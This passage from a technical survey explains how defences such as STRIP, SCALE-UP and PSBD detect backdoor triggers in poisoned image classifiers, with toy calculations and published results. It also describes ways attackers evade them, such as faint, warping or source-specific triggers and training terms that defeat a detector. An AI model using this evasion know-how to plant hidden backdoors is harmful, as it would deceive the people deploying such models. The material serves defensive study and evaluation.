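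ABL's results vary widely between evaluations. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured an attack success of 2.2% after ABL, while Zhao and Wressnegger measured 55.8% with the same type of network and 4.1% with a smaller one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, ABL stopped five of six attacks almost completely but left Blend with a success of 99.99%. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) reports high variance in attack success after ABL even across five random repetitions of the same experiment, so a single run is weak evidence of whether ABL works.

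That paper's replacement method, ABCS, trains on a small subset that it selects by entropy accumulated over training. On CIFAR-10, it averaged above 95% on a combined measure of defence. In Wu and colleagues' version of the measure, a score of 95% means the fall in attack success exceeds the fall in clean accuracy by 90 percentage points.

Other recent methods also rely on the backdoor being learned quickly, but use this differently. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on forecasting models, describes ESTI, a 2025 method that sets its loss threshold from the estimated distribution of losses and splits the data repeatedly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch that absorbs the backdoor while the main network trains. It reports attack success near zero in most cases at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. The branch learns the backdoor faster at higher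 poisoning rates, and clean accuracy was somewhat lower for BadNets and Blend at the 1% rate.

An attacker may also keep the trigger out of the training data, so the network has no trigger to learn quickly. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study FLIP, an attack that changes only labels. On CIFAR-10, flipping 3% of the labels made the network classify 99.7% of truck images containing the trigger as "deer", although no training image contained it. Dey and Islam did not test loss ranking, but the poisoned samples would probably rank high in loss rather than low, because an ordinary truck labelled "deer" should be hard to fit.

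Instead of using loss, another method checks whether each image's label agrees with those of its nearest neighbours. On an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, it detected poisoned images with an AUROC of 0.546 using the poisoned network's own features, barely better than guessing. The AUROC rose to 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image encoder trained without the labels.

A better AUROC did not guarantee a safer model. On two of the four class pairs tested, the Confident Learning method ranked the flipped labels better than the paper's own audit did. But removing the samples it flagged and retraining left the attack more than twice as effective as removing those the audit flagged.

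## How does STRIP detect triggered images by entropy?

STRIP blends an incoming image with a series of clean ones and measures how certain the network is about each blend. Blending makes a network much less certain about most clean images, but a strong trigger still produces the target class with almost full confidence. STRIP therefore flags an image if the average entropy of its blends is unusually low. Unlike the loss-based methods of the last section, it needs no access to training. Gao and colleagues designed it in 2019 for a defender who has a finished model that returns probabilities, and a small set of clean images. (The name is short for "strong intentional perturbation".)

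### The procedure

1. Make N copies of the incoming image x.
2. Draw N clean images at random from a held-out set, and blend one into each copy.
3. Run the N blends through the network and compute the prediction entropy of each.
4. Average the N entropies.
5. Flag x if the average is at or below a threshold.

As a formula, the average is

H(x) = (1/N) Σ_n H_n

where H_n is the prediction entropy of the nth blend. Gao and colleagues used N = 100 in their main tests. The network also classifies the original image, and the system uses that answer if the image passes.

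A toy network with ten classes shows why blending affects clean and triggered images differently. In this network, the logits of a half-and-half blend are the averages of the two images' logits. A clean cat image has a logit of 8 for "cat" and 0 for every other class, and a clean dog image likewise has 8 for "dog" and 0 for the rest. The trigger adds a fixed amount to the logit of the target class, which is neither cat nor dog.

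| Image | Logits before blending (target, cat) | Logits after blending with a dog (target, cat, dog) | Entropy of the blend (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0, 8 | 0, 4, 4 | 1.50 |
| Cat with a trigger worth 24 | 24, 8 | 12, 4, 4 | 0.01 |
| Cat with a trigger worth 10 | 10, 8 | 5, 4, 4 | 1.62 |

Blending halves the strong trigger's contribution, but 12 is still far above 4. Replacing the dog with a frog or a ship changes nothing for the triggered cat, whereas the clean cat now ties with the frog or the ship. The weak trigger also works on the unblended image, where it makes the network choose the target class with a confidence of 0.88. Yet its blend has a higher entropy than the clean cat's, so STRIP would let it through. In this model, STRIP catches only triggers that are stronger than they need to be to work on an unblended image. Attackers often plant such triggers anyway, since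 a trigger has to override the content of every source image.

### Certainty and agreement

STRIP's entropy formula measures how certain the network is about each blend taken alone. It does not measure whether the network predicts the same class for all the blends. Gao and colleagues describe the entropy slightly differently, as a measure of how random the predicted classes are.

A network could assign ten blends of one image to ten different classes, each with 99% confidence. If the other nine classes share the remaining 1% equally, each blend has an entropy of 0.11 bits, so the average is also 0.11 bits. This is below the threshold of about 0.28 for CIFAR-10, so STRIP would flag the image there even though every blend was assigned to a different class. Averaging the ten predictions before computing the entropy would give each class a probability of 0.1, and the entropy would be 3.32 bits,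 the maximum for ten classes.

The two quantities differ by an exact amount:

entropy of the average = average entropy + average KL divergence of each prediction from the average prediction

The last term measures disagreement between the blends. In the example it is 3.21 bits, and STRIP leaves it out.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the network assigns all ten blends to "deer" with a confidence of only 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Every blend gets the same label, but the image passes because the average entropy is 2.24 bits. The entropy of the average prediction is also 2.24 bits. To detect the agreement, a defender would have to count the predicted labels and compute the entropy of the counts, which is zero here.

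Some later papers describe STRIP differently from the 2019 formula. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) and *BELT* (2023) say it collects the predicted labels of the copies and measures their consistency by entropy. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) equates low entropy with consistent predictions. The code for these papers may still follow the 2019 formula, but anyone comparing published entropies should check which version was used. The difference hardly matters for a strong trigger, because the network assigns every blend to the target class with near certainty and every version of the entropy is close to zero. It matters much more for clean images if the network stays confident about each blend while changing its answer between them.

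### Setting the threshold

The defender has no triggered images to calibrate on, so the threshold has to come from clean ones. Gao and colleagues compute the average entropy H(x) for many clean images, assume these values are normally distributed, and set the threshold at the percentile that matches the false rejection rate they will accept.

For a CIFAR-10 network with a small patch trigger, the clean entropies had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which puts the threshold at

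0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

The published figure is 0.28, and rounding in the mean and standard deviation can account for the difference. A network that divides its probability 60:40 between two classes has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so this network's prediction for a typical clean blend is highly uncertain.

A threshold set for one model doesn't transfer to another. A second CIFAR-10 network, with a larger trigger, had a mean entropy of 1.11 bits on clean images and a threshold of 0.38. STRIP also rejects about 1% of clean images whether or not the model has a backdoor, so a few alarms are not evidence that it has one.

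### Results on three image collections

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. These are their 2019 results at a false rejection rate of 1%:

| Data set and trigger | Clean entropy, mean and standard deviation | Threshold | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196, 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189, 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
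| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.97, 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11, 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 0.53, 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

The paper says the false acceptance rate was always below 1% at this setting, but the rate for the square trigger on MNIST was 1.85%, with 37 of 2,000 triggered digits accepted. A comparison table in the paper gives STRIP an overall rate of 0.46%, which matches the average of 1.85% and three zeros. Raising the false rejection rate to 3% lowered the square trigger's false acceptance rate to 0.75%. The heart trigger had no false acceptances at a false rejection rate of 1%, but its false acceptance rate was 1.5% when the false rejection rate was 0.5%.

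On MNIST, even clean images have low entropy, which leaves little room for triggered images to score lower. The clean mean of 0.196 bits corresponds to a 97:3 split between two digits, so the network is nearly certain about most blends. In the paper's illustration, the predicted digit nevertheless changes from blend to blend. The entropy of the averaged prediction could therefore separate clean images from triggered ones better than the average entropy does, though Gao and colleagues didn't compare the two.

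On CIFAR-10, the clean and triggered entropies didn't overlap. With the small patch, the lowest clean-image entropy was 0.029 bits and the highest triggered-image entropy was 7.74 × 10⁻⁹ bits. If only two classes had appreciable probability and every blend gave the same probabilities, that triggered maximum would correspond to a probability of about two in ten billion for the less likely class, or a margin of about 22. With the large pattern, the clean minimum was 0.092 bits and the triggered maximum was 0.005 bits, a wider gap in bits but a much smaller ratio.

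Transparent triggers were slightly harder to detect. The researchers made the small patch between 50% and 90% transparent, trained a new network for each setting, and fixed the false rejection rate at 0.5%. The false acceptance rate was zero up to 80% transparency and 0.10% at 90%, where the attack still succeeded on 99.93% of triggered images. The highest triggered entropy at 90% was 0.62 bits, far above the threshold of 0.22, so blending disrupted at least one faint trigger. Maximum entropy didn't rise steadily with transparency. It fell from 4 × 10⁻⁶ at 50% to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ at 60%, which suggests that differences between training runs matter a good deal.

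STRIP detected even a trigger that covered the whole image. A Hello Kitty picture overlaid at 70% transparency caused no false acceptances or false rejections, although the lowest entropy for a clean image (0.0035) was only slightly above the highest for a triggered one (0.0024). When one network had ten triggers, each with a different target class, the false acceptance rate was at most 0.1%. STRIP did worse on a two-layer network with about 70% clean accuracy than on the eight-layer one, missing 0.6% of triggered images at a 1% false rejection rate. Most of the missed images were no longer classified as the target class, so this rate overstates the harm.

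In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) also tested STRIP on a publicly released backdoored network, whose trigger was a 2 × 2 white square, and it performed worse than on the networks they had trained themselves. STRIP let through 7.30% of triggered images at a false rejection rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. The attack succeeded 97.44% of the time, so failed triggers can explain only about 2.6 percentage points of the misses. Both error rates were zero only for the four networks the team trained itself, although the team reports in the abstract that they are always zero for vision tasks.

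Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, ran the original STRIP code on their own backdoored models. On CIFAR-10, STRIP detected 99.5% of triggered images without rejecting any clean ones. On GTSRB traffic signs, detecting 95% meant rejecting 1.82% of clean images, and detecting 99% meant rejecting 4.66%. These rates are usable for some purposes, but the perfect separation Gao and colleagues found on traffic signs evidently depends on the network or the trigger.

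### What the check costs

With 100 blends, each incoming image requires 100 extra predictions. Gao and colleagues found that about ten were enough for a 20-layer network on GTSRB, since the highest entropy among triggered images was already below the lowest among clean ones. Making ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds, so the check took 1.32 times as long as an ordinary prediction, which took 4.63 milliseconds. Ten predictions took much less than ten times as long as one because the hardware processes them as a batch. A server already running at full capacity would have no room for the extra work, because it would have to classify 11 images for every one it receives.

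A defender without triggered images can't check how many blends per image (N) are needed to separate triggered from clean entropies. Gao and colleagues suggest increasing N until the standard deviation of the clean entropies stops changing much. This works because part of that spread comes from the random choice of partner images and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the entropies of one image's blends have a standard deviation of 0.6 bits, the random error in their average is 0.19 bits with 10 blends and 0.06 with 100. The rest of the spread comes from real differences between images and doesn't shrink.

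The partner images don't have to resemble the network's data. Gao, Kim and colleagues blended traffic signs into CIFAR-10 images and CIFAR-10 images into traffic signs, and still found no false acceptances. This helps a defender who has few clean images, although setting the threshold still requires clean inputs of the kind the model will see.

### When clean entropies are not normal

STRIP sets its threshold from a normal distribution fitted to the entropies of clean images, and this distribution extends below zero even though entropy can't be negative. For the square trigger on MNIST, the clean mean is only 2.65 standard deviations above zero, so a target false rejection rate below about 0.4% gives a negative threshold, and STRIP flags nothing. Gao and colleagues had this problem at 0.05% and left that setting out of their evaluation.

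A cluster of clean images with low entropy causes the opposite problem. Suppose 5% of clean images are so distinctive that their blends have almost no entropy, and the rest follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Together they have a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The formula for a normal distribution puts the 1% threshold at 0.27, so STRIP rejects the whole cluster, which is five times as many clean images as the defender intended.

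Gao, Kim and colleagues dropped the assumption that clean entropies are normally distributed. They sorted the entropies and set the threshold at the desired rank, for example the 20th lowest of 2,000 for a false rejection rate of 1%. This works for a distribution of any shape, but it needs many clean images. With 200, the 1% threshold is the second-lowest entropy, which one unusual image can change.

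Ranking images by entropy can't help if clean and triggered entropies overlap. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) reports this overlap in models trained to do better on under-represented groups. The training used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data. Entropy was high for both clean and triggered inputs, and no threshold separated the two. A defender could therefore lose STRIP's protection through a training choice made for fairness, even if the attacker did nothing to evade detection.

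### Triggers that need a particular source class

Some attackers want a trigger to work only on certain inputs. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a face-recognition system identifies one corrupt administrator as the chief executive when he shows the trigger, but recognises everyone else as usual even if they show it.

Poisoning a single source class isn't enough to achieve this. When Tang and colleagues put a trigger on 200 traffic signs from one class (0.5% of the training set), the network classified more than half of triggered images from all classes as the target. They then added "cover" images from other classes, which carried the trigger but kept their correct labels. With 2% poisoned images and 0.1% cover images, the attack succeeded on 97% of triggered images from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes.

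The network has now learned to look for the trigger together with the content of the source class. Blending keeps the trigger but dilutes that content with features of another class, so the prediction is no longer fixed. Tang and colleagues measured how many clean images STRIP had to reject in order to detect 95% of triggered ones:

| Data set | Ordinary trigger | Source-specific trigger | Source-specific, blending only with the source class |
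|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (43 classes) | 1.82% | 75.4% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0% | 21.6% | 11.3% |

Flagging images at random would reject 95%. The last column gives the defender an unrealistic advantage, because a defender would not normally know which class the attacker had chosen. Even with that advantage, STRIP rejected over half of the clean traffic signs. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the blending, which destroys some of the source-class features even when both images come from that class. They expect detection to be harder with more classes, because fewer of the randomly chosen partner images would belong to the source class.

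Gao and colleagues had tested an easier case, in which seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were source classes. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of triggered images from those seven classes, and on 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered images had a visibly different entropy distribution from clean ones, and the researchers thought a defender with some triggered samples might be able to use this difference. They concluded that without such samples, STRIP is ineffective against triggers of this kind.

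### Triggers that blending destroys

A patch in the corner usually stays recognisable when STRIP blends another image with it. A warp only displaces what is already in the image, and the second image doesn't share that displacement. Nguyen and Tran found that the entropies of warped images under STRIP resembled those from a network without a backdoor.

Nguyen and Tran's training method probably makes the trigger even more fragile. They warped and relabelled 10% of the training images, and gave another 20% a randomly altered warp but kept the correct labels, so the network learned to respond only to the exact warp. On CIFAR-10, the exact warp triggered the backdoor 99.55% of the time, while the network still classified images with an altered warp correctly 93.55% of the time. They added the altered warps to stop the network from relying on pixel-level artefacts, which had exposed the backdoor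 to a different detector.

Triggers spread thinly over the whole image also cause trouble. *NCCR* (2025) reports detection scores for STRIP on 34-layer networks, where 1 is the best possible:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.988 | 0.980 |
| Blended (pattern mixed in) | 0.742 | 0.706 |
| ReFool (imitation of a reflection) | 0.685 | 0.649 |
| SIG (faint wave) | 0.645 | 0.629 |

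The score for blended triggers is hard to reconcile with the perfect Hello Kitty result of 2019. But the entropy gap between clean and triggered images in that test was only about 0.001 bits, and a somewhat fainter pattern or a different network might easily have closed it.

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives more direct evidence that trigger strength matters. It compares triggers with high and deliberately reduced attack success rates. Predictions on inputs with high-success triggers stayed stable as the perturbation grew stronger, and STRIP separated these inputs clearly from clean ones. The weakened triggers lost their effect quickly, and the entropies of their inputs overlapped heavily with clean ones. The toy network's weak trigger behaves the same way. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate for stealth makes the backdoor less useful, but one who plants a faint trigger may evade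 STRIP without intending to.

### STRIP on other kinds of data

Applying STRIP to inputs other than photographs requires a new way to blend them, and a poor choice can make the method fail. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) tested STRIP on malware classifiers, whose inputs are long lists of features that are mostly zero. Adding two of these lists easily produces an input unlike any real program, which raises the entropy even when the trigger is present. STRIP's AUROC was 0.801 for an ordinary backdoor, but below 0.486, slightly worse than guessing, for a selective backdoor that works only for certain malware.

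Sound is easier to blend, since two recordings can play at once. Gao, Kim and colleagues used background noise as a trigger in a network that recognises spoken digits. At a false rejection rate of 3%, STRIP missed 5.3% of triggered recordings, or 3.55% after they excluded those in which the trigger had failed. *SpeechGuard* (2026) uses the same idea to detect triggers in speech recognition. It adds noise to the recording and sets the threshold from benign samples.

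Image segmentation gives every pixel its own label, so *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) computes an entropy for each pixel instead of one for the whole image. It sets the threshold by percentile, as Gao, Kim and colleagues do. The entropies of 250 clean and 250 triggered images overlapped heavily across the attacks the paper tested.

Salmi and Bogucka attacked a network that identifies which of 11 modulation schemes a radio signal uses. Their trigger is the distortion that a transmitter's power amplifier produces when the signal is slightly too strong. When they poisoned 5% of the training signals, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. Under STRIP, the mean entropy was 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones, and detection confidence stayed below 54%.

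Salmi and Bogucka explain this by noting that the trigger changes a signal's amplitude but not its underlying structure. If they used the 2019 formula, the mean of 1.81 shows that the network was far from certain about the perturbed signals, but not whether it still assigned them the target label. It could have assigned that label every time with modest confidence and produced the same average. In that case, counting labels would have caught a trigger that averaging entropies missed.

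The most thorough of the 2026 tests concerns spiking neural networks, which process events over time instead of whole images. Their inputs often come from cameras that record each change in a pixel's brightness as a separate, timed event. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses triggers that change only the timing of events. For example, one squeezes the recording into a short burst while keeping the number of events at each pixel the same.

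Two versions of STRIP have been adapted to recordings of events. One adds up each recording's events over time before blending, which makes a triggered recording identical to its clean original, so STRIP has nothing to detect. The other blends two recordings moment by moment, which preserves their timing. Each test recording was blended with 100 other recordings, and its score was the average entropy of the blends, as in the original formula.

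At a false rejection rate of 1%, random guessing would detect 1% of triggered recordings. The version without timing did no better than that in any of 18 combinations of trigger, data set and network. The version with timing detected at most 2% in all but one combination, where it detected 8% with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Riaño and colleagues conclude that the partner's events hide the change in timing. Six of the 18 combinations use a trigger that only shifts the recording in time. That trigger succeeded on at most 22% of inputs, so missing it matters little. But STRIP also missed the other two triggers, which succeeded on between 53% and 100% of inputs.

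A simple detector found the altered timing without using the network. It checked only how events were distributed over time and, with thresholds set on clean data, caught every recording with either of the two effective triggers.

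## What other image tests use the stability of predictions?

STRIP tests a prediction's stability by blending the image with others, but other tests change the image's brightness or the network itself. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) brightens the image and counts how often the predicted label stays the same, so it needs only predicted labels. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the image unchanged and switches off random parts of the network. It is meant to find poisoned samples in a training set, and it needs access to the network's layers and some clean images. Both tests catch ordinary patch triggers well, but they also flag many clean images, and each misses some attacks almost completely.

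### Brightening the image

Guo and colleagues multiplied every pixel value in CIFAR-10 images by increasing factors, capped the results at full brightness, and tracked the network's confidence in its original prediction. In a clean network, confidence fell whether or not the image had a trigger. In a backdoored network, it fell for clean images but stayed fairly steady for triggered ones.

SCALE-UP turns this into a score called scaled prediction consistency:

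SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which n·x gets the same label as x) / (number of factors)

The defender flags an image if its score exceeds a threshold. Here are three invented images with the factors 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11:

| Image | Original label | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | frog | frog | bird | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | 0.2 |
| Ship with trigger | deer | deer | deer | deer | deer | bird | 0.8 |
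| Clean aeroplane, pale sky | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | 1.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 catches the triggered ship and lets the frog through, but it also flags the clean aeroplane.

Five factors allow only six scores, which makes the threshold hard to set. Suppose 3% of clean images score 1.0 and the defender will accept a false rejection rate of 1%. The threshold then has to be 1.0, and since no score can exceed that, the test never flags an image. This happened in *IDEA* (2026), which adapted SCALE-UP to AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. With a target false rejection rate of 1%, SCALE-UP flagged nothing, clean or triggered, for any of the backdoored agents. STRIP caught 93.7% of the steps with a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% of those with any other kind of trigger.

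The version of SCALE-UP described so far is "data-free", because it needs no clean images. Guo and colleagues noticed that clean images of some classes keep their labels under brightening much more often than others. Their "data-limited" version therefore uses clean images from each class (100 per class in the main tests) to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of that class's scores. It subtracts μ/σ for the predicted class from the image's score, after bringing the two terms to a similar size. If two classes have the same σ and their clean images average 0.6 and 0.2, images in the first class have three times as much subtracted. (The more usual correction would be (SPC − μ)/σ.)

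### Bright images, dark images and grey triggers

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the first factor, ×3, brings any pixel above one third to full brightness. A pale photograph therefore becomes almost entirely white at ×3 and hardly changes at higher factors. The network receives nearly the same image five times, so the five labels are effectively one label counted five times. If the network classifies white images as "aeroplane", every pale photograph of an aeroplane will look suspicious because its label stays the same.

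Very dark images cause a different problem. A pixel of 0.02 becomes 0.22 at ×11, so brightening may make the object easier to recognise. Pure black stays black at any factor. An MNIST digit is mostly white strokes on a black background, so brightening changes little except the grey edges. Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP may fail on MNIST and on GTSRB traffic signs. They suspect that networks also overfit the clean images in such simple data sets, but for MNIST the pixel values alone would explain much of the failure.

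The same arithmetic applies to triggers. A black-and-white checkerboard stays the same at every factor, but a patch made of two greys, 0.4 and 0.8, becomes a plain white square at ×3. A faint blended pattern that raises a pixel from 0.50 to 0.55 also disappears, because both values hit the cap. When Li and colleagues ran SCALE-UP on GTSRB, it detected every image poisoned with a checkerboard patch but only 28.6% of those with a blended trigger. In both cases, it also flagged about a third of the clean images.

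### Why a trigger might survive brightening

Guo and colleagues also offer a theorem. They model the network as a kernel regression, in which every training image votes for its own label and images closer to the input get more weight. The probability of the target class for an input z is

φ_t(z) = Σ_target K(z, x_i) / Σ_all K(z, x_i), with K(a, b) = exp(−2γ‖a − b‖²)

where the upper sum covers only training images labelled as the target class, and γ > 0 controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Suppose half the training set is poisoned, and each poisoned image is a copy of a clean one with the trigger added. A triggered input shares the trigger with the poisoned copies but not with the clean originals, so it lies closer to the copies, which get more than half of the total weight. According to the theorem, this remains true when the input is multiplied by any factor n ≥ 1.

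The extension to n > 1 also assumes that the trigger's pixel values, multiplied by their differences from the clean pixels, average roughly zero. This assumption fails for a dark trigger on a bright background. For example, if a trigger pixel is 0.2 where clean images have 0.8, multiplying by 5 raises it to 1.0, which is 0.2 away from the clean value but 0.8 away from the trigger value the network learned. In this model, brightening therefore makes the trigger look more like the clean pixels.

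A poisoning rate of 50% is also far above the 5–10% used in the experiments. Guo and colleagues extend the conclusion informally to networks that overfit the trigger. The proof ignores the brightness cap and covers only triggered images. A detector also needs the predicted labels of clean images to change, and the theorem does not show that they will.

### SCALE-UP's results

These are AUROCs from 2023 for CIFAR-10 networks:

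| Attack | SCALE-UP, data-free | SCALE-UP, data-limited | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.989 |
| Label-consistent (clean-label) | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| PhysicalBA (patch that may move or change) | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
| TUAP (clean-label, whole-image pattern) | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.671 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.475 |
| ISSBA (noise that varies by image) | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.498 |

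STRIP does no better than guessing on the last two attacks, while SCALE-UP detects both well. SCALE-UP's performance depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. When Guo and colleagues replaced the brightening with random noise and kept everything else the same, the data-free AUROC fell to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. Performance also depends on the architecture. On Tiny ImageNet, the data-free AUROC for ISSBA was 0.948 with a residual network but 0.767 with VGG-19, an older design.

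SCALE-UP also detected triggers that work only on one source class, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.617 for STRIP. Brightening adds no features of another class, so it may preserve more of the source-class content that these triggers depend on. The check took about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction when the network processed the copies as a batch.

The researchers then tried to defeat their own test. When they lowered the poisoning rate to 0.4%, the backdoor attack's success rate fell below 70%, but the AUROC stayed above 0.95 for the triggered images that still fooled the network. They did much better by adding a loss term that trained the network to give brightened triggered images their original labels, which reduced the AUROC to 0.467. The term is ordinary cross-entropy on extra images, so an attacker who can only poison data could presumably get a similar effect by contributing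 brightened triggered images with correct labels.

Small amounts of random noise stopped this attack's trigger from working but barely affected the ordinary backdoor. Guo and colleagues suggest that defenders could add noise to incoming images, but they didn't test an attacker who prepares for both brightening and noise.

### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally during training to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout, a common approximation to Bayesian uncertainty, uses it on a trained network, which classifies the same input several times with different units off. The standard deviation of the top class's probability across these runs measures the uncertainty.

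Li and colleagues first tried this measure on CIFAR-10, expecting low uncertainty for poisoned samples because networks learn them easily. It worked for BadNets. Under WaNet, however, poisoned samples were sometimes as uncertain as clean ones or more so. They were also slightly more uncertain under Adaptive-Blend, which plants a blended trigger and adds triggered images with correct labels to make the poison harder to find. Tripling the pixel values before applying dropout further narrowed the gap between poisoned and clean samples under WaNet.

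The standard deviation compares the dropout runs only with one another, so it can miss a change from the original label. If the network labels an image "cat" without dropout but "deer" with a probability of 0.9 in every dropout run, the standard deviation is zero. Li and colleagues therefore measured how often dropout changed the original label, which separated clean and poisoned samples much better. At a suitable dropout rate, the label changed in around 80% of runs for clean samples and almost never for poisoned ones.

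In the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, almost all the clean samples that changed label under BadNets and WaNet moved to the target class. This shift toward the target class was weaker under ISSBA. On Tiny ImageNet, clean samples mostly moved to some other class, and only some moved to the target.

Even a strong drift of this kind is not evidence of a backdoor, because a clean network's predictions drift too. In Li and colleagues' clean network, about 60% of the clean training samples that changed label moved to a single class. They suggest that future work might use this drift to identify the target class, but on Tiny ImageNet it would often indicate the wrong class.

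### The PSBD score

PSBD measures how much confidence the original answer loses:

PSU(x) = P_c(x) − (1/k) Σ_i P_c,i(x)

Prediction shift uncertainty (PSU) is the probability of the predicted class without dropout minus its average probability over several runs with dropout. If a clean image of a cat has a confidence of 0.95 without dropout and an average of 0.10 over three runs with dropout, its PSU is 0.85. A triggered image whose confidence falls from 0.99 to an average of 0.98 has a PSU of 0.01. Low values are suspicious, so the defender flags any sample whose PSU is below the 25th percentile for clean validation images.

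A blurry clean image with an initial confidence of only 0.35 can never have a PSU above 0.35, so the test may flag it just because the network's initial confidence was low. The test may also flag clean images that already belong to the target class. If clean samples drift to that class, these images should keep their label and therefore also have a low PSU. In CIFAR-10 they make up a tenth of the clean data.

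Li and colleagues attribute the drift to "neuron bias". During training, some paths through the network come to favour particular classes, and poisoning creates an especially strong path to the target class. Without dropout, a clean image of a cat has enough cat features to outweigh this bias. Dropout removes many of those features, so the bias determines the prediction. A triggered image already relies on the path to the target class, so dropout has little effect on its prediction.

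As evidence, they compared the last layer's features for a clean image and its triggered copy. The features looked very different without dropout and nearly identical with it. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because two inputs that both end up in the target class would probably have similar final features whatever the cause. A stronger test would be to remove the supposed path and see whether the drift stops. They acknowledge that the method has little theoretical support.

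PSBD depends heavily on the dropout rate, which the defender must tune without any known poisoned samples. It looks for a rate at which about 80% of runs change the label of clean validation images and the gap in this share between validation images and the whole training set is largest. Poisoned samples create the gap because they keep their labels. If 10% of the training set is poisoned and none of those samples change label, the share for the whole set is 72%, a gap of 8 points. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the gap is only 0.8 points, which ordinary differences between training and validation images could easily hide.

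Li and colleagues compared PSBD with SCALE-UP and STRIP at fixed thresholds. These figures are averages over seven attacks, six of them at a 10% poisoning rate. Each cell gives the share of poisoned samples caught, then the share of clean samples wrongly flagged:

| Data set | PSBD | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4%, 13.6% | 89.9%, 24.4% | 68.9%, 10.7% |
| GTSRB | 95.5%, 19.2% | 45.4%, 33.8% | 61.4%, 9.9% |
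| Tiny ImageNet | 92.9%, 12.1% | 72.2%, 25.1% | 53.8%, 9.5% |

PSBD detected every WaNet sample on CIFAR-10, while STRIP detected 5%. When few images are poisoned, however, PSBD can flag far more clean images than poisoned ones. For Adaptive-Blend at a 1% poisoning rate, it flagged about 491 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but also about 9,100 clean ones.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack that added the PSU of all training samples to the loss, so that clean samples would have low values too. PSBD still caught at least 96.7% of poisoned samples, apparently because its selection rule gave a dropout rate of 0.8 instead of 0.7. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack applied the extra term only once every 50 training steps. The attack also requires the attacker to control training, whereas PSBD is meant for defenders who train the network themselves.

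### Dropout in a small network

An earlier experiment suggests that the success of dropout tests depends on the size of the network. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models* (2020), Jin, Zhang and colleagues applied dropout to the fully connected layers of four backdoored networks and counted label changes. Triggered images kept their labels more often than clean ones in an eight-layer traffic-sign network and two 16-layer face-recognition networks. Label changes did not distinguish triggered images from clean ones in a four-layer MNIST network.

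Jin and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of units that carry the backdoor in such a simple network. Switching off a few of them can disable the trigger, so predictions on triggered images become as unstable as those on clean ones. Another result supports this explanation. When they added random noise to the weights instead of switching units off, the backdoor survived, and they detected triggered MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.927.

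The positive results of Jin and colleagues don't contradict the later pilot study by Li and colleagues. Jin and colleagues used only BadNets-style attacks, for which even the standard deviation worked in the pilot study. They also counted changes of label, as PSBD's shift measurements do.

### How the tests rank against later ones

*IBD-PSC* (2024) adapts SCALE-UP by multiplying parameters inside the network instead of pixels. It amplifies the parameters of batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's outputs. Unlike pixel values, these parameters aren't capped at a maximum brightness. In all three backdoored networks that the paper illustrates, confidence in poisoned samples stayed nearly unchanged while confidence in clean ones fell. However, the defender needs the model's weights. *TED++* (2025) also criticises SCALE-UP for its limited pixel range and counts IBD-PSC among the most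 effective recent defences.

*RPP* adds Gaussian noise to the image three times and averages the largest change in any class's probability. A small change is suspicious, and the threshold comes from 100 clean images. The paper compares several stability tests on CIFAR-10 training sets in which one class is larger than the other nine. Averaging its results over ten attacks gives these shares of poisoned samples caught and clean samples wrongly flagged:

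| Test | One class twice as large | One class 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| RPP | 91.2%, 10.8% | 71.3%, 13.2% |
| IBD-PSC | 86.9%, 12.7% | 62.7%, 19.2% |
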